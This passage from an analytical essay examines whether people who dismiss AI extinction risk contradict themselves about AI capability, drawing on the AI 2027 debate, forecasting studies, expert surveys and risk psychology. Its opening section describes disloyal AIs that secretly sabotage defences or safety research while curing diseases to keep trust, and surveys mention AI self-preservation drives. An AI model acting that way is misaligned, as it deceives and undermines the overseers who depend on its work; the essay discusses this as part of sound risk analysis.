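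Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in comments on LessWrong that in the catastrophic ending nobody ever works out how to make AI loyal to anyone (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). The most capable AIs are all disloyal, so the only systems able to build the best defences want people to be defenceless. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that these AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. They could still cure cancer, which would help them keep people's trust.

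The AI in this scenario is therefore good at both attack and defence, but its goals don't include defending people, so there is no contradiction. The ending does depend heavily on a premise about control, that no trustworthy AI will be close enough behind the leaders to matter. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival could block any particular attack, such as a biological weapon. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose.

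Tom Davidson, another commenter, doubts that six months would be decisive when building physical infrastructure takes years. He also thinks people might catch a disloyal AI neglecting their defence. They could ask it for the 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo expects people would disagree about what the omission meant and so fail to act.

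Kokotajlo also concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which had to be short and simple. Buterin has found an assumption that the ending depends on, but not a contradiction. A reader who expects slower progress or several companies in close competition can accept everything *AI 2027* assumes about AI's abilities and still reject its ending.

The same reasoning applies to the hope that AI will help make AI safe. Davidson compares withholding defences to sabotaging safety research, since a disloyal AI could secretly do either job badly despite being excellent at it. But this only explains why systems that are already disloyal would not help. Someone who expects AI to automate all other AI research must explain why earlier, more trustworthy systems would not make good progress on safety first.

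### Doubting the cures without denying the danger

People who warn that superintelligence is dangerous may seem inconsistent if they also doubt that it would cure diseases quickly. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons for that doubt. AI companies trained their models on billions of examples of writing, pictures and music, but there is no comparable dataset on the chemistry of the human body. Users can also judge a picture in seconds, while researchers may need decades to learn whether a treatment for ageing works and is safe.

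The post's author mentions only "many grievous risks and downsides", without naming them, and does not say that superintelligence would cause extinction. In the comments, the author warns that letting a superintelligence gather medical data however it liked would lead to a "body horror dystopia". Neither remark assumes an ability that the author denies in the post, so neither contradicts the author's doubts about medicine.

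Someone could also predict extinction without being inconsistent, because damaging a body is much easier than repairing it. The author expects that the first several thousand patients to receive cancer-killing nanobots would die in surprising and gruesome ways. Those deaths would be a failure for a doctor, but not for a machine trying to kill people.

The lack of data would still limit some attacks. A superintelligence trying to create a virus that spreads silently for months and then kills everyone would also need detailed knowledge of the body and might need experiments to get it. A writer who thinks it could work this out by pure reasoning can't also say that missing data would prevent it from designing a cure. She could still say that clinical trials would delay the cure.

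One commenter avoids this inconsistency by assuming that a superintelligence would be highly capable when he discusses both its benefits and its dangers. He thinks it could run trillions of miniature laboratory experiments and might quickly develop a cure for ageing if it shared human aims. He also wants developers to stop before building one because he thinks it would be dangerous.

### Writers who expect great ability on both sides

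Several prominent people who warn of AI risk make the same assumption, that the general problem-solving abilities that make an AI useful can also make it harmful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) states this as a linking premise.

Amodei is especially explicit about the capabilities he assumes. His essay on the dangers of AI repeats, word for word, the definition of "powerful AI" from his essay on the benefits. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies can run at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down. Because both essays use the same definition, readers can check whether he assumes a stronger or weaker AI in one than in the other without saying so.

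He does expect defence to be harder than attack in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise the response. His reasoning doesn't depend on AI being bad at medicine. He may be wrong, but he states the premise that critics of *AI 2027* had to find for themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more pessimistic than Amodei but equally consistent about capability. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say that such AI could bring cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing far sooner. They accept that delaying it would cost lives if it were not going to kill the same people anyway. They think that building it in a hurry would bring disaster because nobody would have made it share human aims.

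Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend using narrow AI to speed up medical research, since they think it can help without endangering humanity. Like many optimists, they therefore reject the linking premise for narrow tools, so they can't call an optimist inconsistent for promising cures from such tools while dismissing the risk of extinction. But if the optimist promises cures from superintelligence, they can fairly ask why it would be safe.

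## What do surveys and forecasting studies show about people who rate the risk low?

In the most detailed study of this question, people who rated the risk of an AI catastrophe very low and people who rated it high expected AI to become equally capable, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. This counts against the simple version of the charge of inconsistency, at least for the people in the study, because the first group did not assume that AI would stay weak.

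Essayists who reassure readers about AI risk seldom say how capable they expect AI to be, so critics have to infer it. Researchers can survey the same people about both capability and risk and compare their answers.

### An eight-week argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, usually no more than two years ahead. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject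 well.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Hardly any participants changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

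The table gives the median answers to some of the study's questions. "Powerful AI" means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
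| Chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| Chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only when it is powerful in this sense, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is the first figure divided by the third. This is 0.12/90, or about 0.13%, for the sceptics and 20/88, or about 23%, for the concerned group, which is roughly 170 times higher. If the sceptics replaced their 90% with the concerned group's 88%, their overall estimate of the risk would barely change.

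These results are only approximate, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another. In the study, for example, the sceptics' median chances of a very bad outcome from AI were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% from then until 3023. These add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole period was 30%.

The question about powerful AI also leaves out timing. Two people can agree that it will probably exist by 2100 even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2090. The later date would leave only ten years for a catastrophe before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues identify timing as one of the main sources of disagreement. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

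The sceptics did not expect enormous benefits from AI either. Their median estimate of the chance of explosive economic growth was 2%. Everyone in the concerned group thought such growth more likely than any sceptic did, since the lowest estimate in that group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics expected society to change slowly, for better and for worse.

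The participants disagreed about how AI's benefits and dangers are connected. Ten of the 22 thought explosive growth by 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that AI useful enough to produce such growth would be evidence of dangerous AI to come. Others thought people could achieve such growth only if they had learned to control AI. Both groups of participants included people on each side, so a critic can't assume that a sceptic accepts the linking premise in this form.

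### Are the sceptics' reasons coherent?

The sceptics expected people to stay in charge for centuries even with powerful AI, for several reasons. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and thought it would need both to gain power over the physical world. They also thought companies and governments are slow to adopt new technology, or might decide not to use powerful AI widely at all.

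These reasons are compatible with a 90% chance of powerful AI, because the study's definition covers only cognitive work and allows for people to remain better in up to 5% of domains. For example, an AI could design better engines than any engineer and still need a mechanic to install them.

They have to be very reliable, however, to justify the sceptics' numbers. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI at 0.13%, or odds of about 750 to 1 against. The possibility that people won't use the technology widely explains little of this, so the other reasons have to explain nearly all of it. Excluding the 20.4% chance of limited use leaves a chance of about 70% that powerful AI exists and is widely used. Dividing the 0.12% overall chance of catastrophe by 69.6% gives about 0.17%, only slightly higher than 0.13%.

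The year 2450 is harder to defend. If powerful AI arrives by 2100, the remaining obstacles have to last another 350 years, even though AI would by then be better than people at most of the work of designing robots. Richards and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they expected robotics to keep its present pace in a world with superintelligence. Some of the sceptics avoided this difficulty by arguing that people will choose to stay in charge and will succeed, which doesn't require AI to have any particular weakness. Three of the 11 sceptics said they did not expect AI ever to displace people in this way.

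Some remarks come closer to the inconsistency that critics allege. One sceptic, whom the researchers called "Eve", wrote that language models are "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis". This may have been a fair description of the systems of 2023, but it is a poor reason for confidence about a century in which powerful AI will probably exist. Eve would be inconsistent only if she expected powerful AI and relied on this remark to dismiss its danger. Another sceptic, "Gus", doubted that larger versions of existing models would become sentient, so he did not think superintelligence was inevitable by 2100. He could still expect powerful AI, which falls well short of superintelligence, but he was wrong to treat sentience as a requirement for great capability.

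Most of these people were not dismissive, either. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They put the chance of a very bad outcome by 2100 at 7.6%, counting extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. They gave a 4% chance to one such outcome, a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, while the concerned group gave it 2%. Over the next thousand years, they put the chance of at least one very bad outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

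The study was very small, and the organisers chose sceptics who had explained their earlier forecasts well. These sceptics are probably more careful than the average writer who dismisses AI risk. Their views show that someone can expect powerful AI and rate the risk low without contradiction, but not how many people do so.

### Tools that people can turn off

Severin Field surveyed a larger and more varied group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from the most common objections in earlier interviews with AI researchers.

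| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
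| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals and that people could turn it off. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other, the "uncontrollable agent" view, combined concern about catastrophe with the belief that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself.

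The beliefs in the first cluster are about what AI will tend to do and whether people can control it. None of them implies that AI will be weak, so a person could hold all three and still expect AI to cure most diseases. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Participants who wanted such AI soon agreed more strongly that people could always turn AI off (an average of 3.4 out of 5) than those who wanted nobody ever to build it (1.8). A person can consistently want very capable AI soon because they think people can control it.

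The 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about did assume that AI would remain limited for now. Whether they were consistent depends on what benefits they expected from AI and when. Field did not ask about benefits, so we can't tell from his survey.

He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. Of the participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, and so accounted for only about 5% of the variation in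 that belief.

Field's experiment gives some evidence against his explanation. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary magazine article about AI, and then asked for their views again. Their views changed too little for him to conclude that the reading had any effect. The short reading time may explain this, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration changed their views just as little after weeks of reading and arguing.

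Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more eager to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, lists selection bias as a general weakness of expert surveys, along with framing effects, in which a question's wording changes the answers. Field's percentages are therefore at best a rough guide to what AI experts as a whole believe.

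### Panels that ask about benefits and harms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a newer project, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month about both sides of AI. The panel includes superforecasters, members of the public, and experts such as computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the harms of AI under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A few weeks later, the panel forecast the benefits of AI, also for slow and rapid progress, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring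 Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes those forecasts. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |

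The experts expected more capable AI to bring both larger benefits and larger harms. An author who promised the life expectancy in the last column of the table but quoted the 2% risk from the middle column would be inconsistent in the way alleged, because the two figures rest on different assumptions about AI capability. By the experts' estimates, that author would understate the risk fivefold.

However, the survey could not have detected this mistake, because it specified how capable AI would be in each scenario. The experts therefore could not assume strong AI for one answer and weak AI for another, as an essayist can. We also can't tell from the published medians whether the experts who expected the longest lives also expected the least danger.

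The forecasters attributed the extra risk to the speed of progress as well as to what AI would be able to do. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Someone who expects great benefits from AI but gradual progress can therefore give a lower risk estimate than someone who expects the same abilities by 2030.

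The slow scenario may assume more capable AI than its name suggests. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario in an earlier LEAP survey described something close to AGI by 2030. If the same is true of the 2026 surveys, the experts' 2% is their estimate of the risk from fairly strong AI, and they might have given a lower figure for AI that stays weak.

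The critic also noticed that the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. The institute revised its report, according to comments on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The error affected the scenarios' reported probabilities but not the forecasts that take a scenario as given.

By 2026, superforecasters and experts had very similar expectations of AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming AGI arrives,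 the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. So low expectations of AI's abilities can't explain why superforecasters have tended to rate the risk of extinction lower than experts have.

### How have the sceptics' forecasts fared?

Superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a wide range of risks and technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that, on four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, while experts had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability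 of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds the same pattern in forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

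The largest surprise was in mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Few people had predicted such progress. Eric Schmidt did in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

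People who expected fast progress also made this mistake. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete, and by early March the forecast already seemed too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

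Other forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is only one test, but hacking ability matters more than most abilities for judging harm.

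How much these errors weaken the case for low risk depends on which part of the case they affect. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, so faster progress mainly means it may arrive sooner. Suppose a sceptic thinks that each year with powerful AI carries a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. If she moves her expected arrival date from 2090 to 2035, her estimate of the risk by 2100 should rise from about 0.1% to about 0.65%, which is still far below 20%. If she also thinks that an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, she should raise the yearly figure as well.

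The sceptics' belief that society changes slowly has proved more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that there have been none. Expecting slow change also worked well outside AI. In the 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change.

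Accurate forecasting over a few years doesn't show who is right about the long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had been settled, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The AI results are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow technical progress, but people on both sides of the extinction debate had made such forecasts.

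### Liking a technology and judging its risks

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge that a technology with large benefits has small risks, and that one with large risks has small benefits. This tendency could lead people to praise AI's powers and overlook its dangers without noticing any conflict.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. They found a robust inverse relationship between the two ratings, which was linked to whether a person viewed the activity favourably overall. Someone who liked nuclear power, for example, would tend to rate it as both useful and safe.

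Risk and benefit often go together, because people have little reason to tolerate something both dangerous and useless. Greater AI capability can increase both, so the habit of assuming that high benefit means low risk is especially likely to mislead people about AI.

The 1994 study could not show that a favourable feeling caused the judgements. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) tested this in two experiments. In the first, some participants had to answer under time pressure, which left less opportunity for careful thought, and the inverse relationship between their judgements of risk and benefit became stronger. In the second, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text gave information about either the benefits or the risks, but not both. Participants told that the benefits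 were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar, Lee and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with many more participants. It again found a strong negative relationship between judgements of risk and benefit for all three technologies. Unlike in the original experiment, however, people who read that a technology had low benefits did not judge it to be riskier.

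This habit would lead people who are excited about AI to underrate its danger while expecting it to cure diseases, and people who dislike AI to doubt the cures while fearing catastrophe. Both groups could hold inconsistent assumptions about its capability, because neither started from a view of what AI can do. The replication suggests that the effect may be weaker for critics who start by downplaying AI's benefits, since low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier.

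The LEAP surveys indirectly test whether the habit shapes opinions of AI, and it doesn't seem to at the level of whole groups. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. If the inverse relationship held between these groups, superforecasters should have expected the least harm and the public the most. But the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

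A simpler explanation is that the public expects AI to have less effect of any kind. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration, the group that expected the most growth also expected the most danger.

The habit may still operate within each group. Members of the public who like AI may rate its risks lower than those who don't, and a comparison of group totals would hide this. Field found that people who want AGI soon also think they can turn it off. The habit would produce this pattern, but so would careful reasoning, because someone who believes AI is controllable has a good reason to want it sooner.

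An experiment like the one on nuclear power could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell some participants only about AI's medical promise, then ask all participants whether the same system could help design a virus and how likely it is that someone would manage to use it that way. If hearing about the medical promise lowered only their estimates of successful misuse, they might have become more confident in safeguards. If it also lowered their estimates of what the system could do, they would be making the mistake critics allege, because they would have judged AI less able to do harm after hearing how much it could do.

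## How common is the inconsistency in published dismissals?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many dismissals of AI risk rest on inconsistent assumptions about AI capability. To support the claim that they "commonly" do, critics would need to know how many authors have dismissed the risk and what share of them contradict themselves, which a list of examples doesn't show.

Studying the authors whom critics discuss most, such as Andreessen, can't show how common the inconsistency is, because those authors attracted attention partly by being accused of it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 authors who dismiss AI risk, 50 contradict themselves. Critics accuse 20 of those 50 and wrongly accuse 10 of the other 950. Anyone who studied only the 30 accused authors would find that 20, or 67%, were inconsistent, although the true rate was 5%.

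Selection can also make authors look too consistent, as it may have done in the adversarial collaboration, whose organisers chose sceptics with well-explained forecasts.

### A large sample of podcast guests

*Why They Disagree* comes closest to a systematic sample. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one, from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman's guests are not typical of everyone who writes about AI, but he did not choose them for their alleged inconsistency.

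The study can't measure inconsistency, however, because its method assumes that speakers mean to be coherent. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, and the models supplied premises that would make the argument coherent. A speaker whose real assumptions contradicted each other could therefore appear consistent.

The researchers also compared only arguments from different speakers. On existential risk, they excluded 40 pairs in which the same person had reached one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. This made sense in a study of disagreement between people, but someone looking for people who contradict themselves would start with those 40 pairs.

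Many of the pairs might be compatible. The models classified each pair they compared by whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. They classified optimistic and pessimistic conclusions as contradictory in 82% of pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. The AI researcher Sergey Levine, for example, argued that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models classified this single conclusion as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability, but it does not contradict itself.

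### Catalogues of sceptical arguments

Counting inconsistent dismissals requires a list of dismissals. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) contains one of the longest lists of sceptical arguments, which expands earlier ones from Turing, Russell and others. It names 35 objections and sorts them into six groups.

| Group | Number of named objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off |
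| Technical | 13 | We can always just turn it off |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research yet |
| Ethical | 4 | Let the smarter beings win |
| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers are not worried |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems |

Only about seven of the 35 objections Yampolskiy listed depend on AI lacking some ability. Examples are that superintelligence is impossible and that AI can't generate novel plans. The others concern matters such as AI's motives, people's control over it, and whether safety research is worth the money. An author who promises powerful AI would usually have to make one of those seven objections to contradict herself directly. But this doesn't mean that a fifth of dismissals rely on weak AI, because Yampolskiy listed each objection once, however many people had made it.

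He also left one of the most relevant objections for future work, namely that AI's risks are so small compared with benefits such as immortality and free labour that people can ignore them. This objection is a good place to look for inconsistency because anyone who makes it has to promise great benefits while playing down harm.

Yampolskiy strongly opposes the views he lists. He likens denying AI risk to denying climate change and thinks the remedy is education, although he also calls sceptics smart and ethical. In his interview with Fridman, he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. His opinions don't make his list wrong, but a sceptic might have worded the objections more persuasively. His categories may also be hard to apply. A wiki page, *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, describes many of his arguments as very similar, so two people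 could easily file the same passage under different headings.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey with the same main title, sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". For example, it puts claims that dangerous AI is a long way off under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion". Anyone who used these headings to classify a text would be assuming, before checking, that its author was mistaken.

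The 2023 survey cites many named people, but some of them don't dismiss the risk. Rohin Shah, for example, put the chance that things go well by default at 90%, and the remaining 10% is too high to justify little or no concern.

Both surveys are also too old to represent the current debate. They predate *AI as Normal Technology* and the replies to the extinction warnings of September 2026. A sample drawn from them would mostly show how people argued when AI was much weaker.

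Swoboda and colleagues' work is more recent, but it covers only the three arguments they considered most popular. They noticed that scepticism about existential risk appears far more often in interviews, blogs and social media than in academic journals. A count limited to journals would therefore miss most of it.

### When a group contradicts itself but its members don't

Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2016), in *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science*, report more than a hundred pairs of incompatible arguments in writing by climate contrarians. In one pair, one argument is that the temperature record is too unreliable to measure global warming, and the other is that the record shows warming stopped in 1998.

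Some of the pairs conflict only when a further premise is added, as do promises and reassurances about AI. Climate contrarians say that carbon dioxide has little effect on temperature, and also that the climate has often changed naturally. Both claims could be true if the natural causes had been very strong. Lewandowsky and colleagues add the premise that small changes in sunlight set off the past warming. In that case the climate must be sensitive, and extra carbon dioxide should warm it considerably.

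Lewandowsky and colleagues mostly treat climate contrarianism "as if it were a single intellectual entity". They recognise that each person might hold only one view from each contradictory pair, and respond with examples of individuals who seem to hold both. The Australian sceptic Ian Plimer, for instance, wrote in one book both that carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm and that temperature and carbon dioxide "are not connected". Such examples show that some individuals contradict themselves, but not how many do.

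They also argue that contradictions across the group matter in themselves. Thousands of climate scientists have produced one coherent account, whereas contrarians don't try to settle their differences. This argument is harder to apply to AI. More than 95% of climate specialists agree that people are causing global warming, but in Field's survey 43% of participants thought that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. People who dismiss AI risk also have no shared theory. Andreessen expects AI to help people take on every disease, while Bender and Hanna think promises of AI salvation are hype. None of the three believes that AI is both enormously powerful and greatly overrated, though a critic who grouped them as "the sceptics" could accuse them of believing both.

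People who warn of AI risk deserve the same care. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no single text unifies the AI safety community. Yampolskiy thinks people can't permanently control superintelligence, and other safety researchers are trying to work out how to control it. Their disagreement doesn't make any of them inconsistent.

Research on conspiracy theories shows how statistics can create the same confusion. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British students how strongly they agreed with various theories about Princess Diana's death. Students who agreed more with the theory that she faked her death also tended to agree more with the theory that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). A second study, of 102 students, found a similar pattern for the theories that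 Osama bin Laden was still alive and that he had died before American forces raided his compound. Many writers took these results as proof that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions.

Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, objected that such a correlation can arise even if nobody believes either theory. The students' average agreement with the faked-death theory was only 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a student who answered 2 was more sympathetic to it than average. In an extreme hypothetical case, 90 students answer 1 to both questions and 10 answer 3 to both. The correlation is then 1.0, although no student agrees with either theory.

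Hagen also quotes an example from Lee Basham. If you lose your keys, you may strongly suspect that they are in the front door and also strongly suspect that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places. An author who offers several possible reasons not to worry about AI may likewise suspect that each is true without believing that they all are.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested the objection on 7,641 adults and 28 pairs of contradictory theories. They also asked the participants whether they believed the official account of each event. Among people who did, the average correlation was 0.43, mainly because those who rejected one conspiracy theory usually rejected the other as well. Among people who disbelieved the official account, it was −0.13, so those who favoured one theory were slightly less likely to favour its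 rival. van Prooijen and colleagues did find some people who believed both theories in a pair, but not many.

A survey about AI could go wrong in the same way. Agreement that AI will cure most diseases could correlate with agreement that it will always be too weak to do harm, even if nobody believed both. Researchers would have to count the people who agreed with both statements.

The percentages of a group that hold each of two views must add up to more than 100 to prove that some members hold both. If 70% expect the cures and 50% expect AI to stay weak, at least 20% must expect both, because 70 + 50 − 100 = 20. If the figures are 40% and 30%, it is possible that nobody expects both.

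### How to make a sound count

A count should begin with a rule for which texts to include, so that researchers can't just choose the ones they remember. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion pieces, for example, researchers searched a press archive's debate and opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 for "artificial intelligence", its Swedish equivalent and "AI". They read the results and kept the 74 articles that were really about AI. A study of dismissals could use a similar search and keep only pieces whose main argument is a dismissal of AI risk. It would also have to search podcasts, blogs and social media.

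The researchers should then sample authors at random rather than texts, because a few prolific people could otherwise dominate the result. If one author repeats the same contradiction in 41 columns and nine consistent authors write one column each, 82% of the columns are inconsistent but only 10% of the authors are.

An author may promise cures from AI in one article and dismiss the danger in another, so the researchers need to collect each author's statements about both. They should take these statements from a period of, say, two years, because people such as Schmidt change their minds. They should also collect about the same amount of material from each author, because someone who has recorded 50 podcasts has had many more chances to contradict themselves than someone who has written one article.

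Each statement needs a note of which AI systems it describes. In his interview with Fridman, Yann LeCun argued that language models give someone trying to make biological weapons no meaningful help beyond what search engines and libraries offer. He also predicted that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The extracts in *Why They Disagree* show that the first claim is about existing models and the second about future ones. Without a note of that difference, a reader might wrongly record a contradiction.

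Two people should then separately judge each author, using the five questions about benefits, harms and capability. They should not know the author's name, since someone who dislikes Andreessen may be quicker to find fault with him. Removing names won't always hide who the author is, because many readers would recognise his comparison of AI to a toaster. It would help if one judge was worried about AI and the other was not.

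The judges also need clear instructions. *TACT* (2026), a method for analysing texts with several AI models, requires each model to cite the relevant passage and give its reasons before assigning a label, and includes a label for passages that fit none of the others. Judges of AI risk dismissals could likewise quote the two conflicting statements and name the premise that connects them. They should be free to answer "undecidable" when an author's meaning is unclear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) instructs coders to record what a paper argues against and whether it merely describes a claim. Similar instructions would stop a judge from treating a claim that an author only reports, or grants for the sake of argument, as the author's own belief.

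Finally, the same judges should assess warnings of AI risk in the same way, ideally mixed in with the dismissals. Bareis and colleagues' review of the tacit assumptions behind warnings of existential risk would help the judges know what to look for.

### What the results could show

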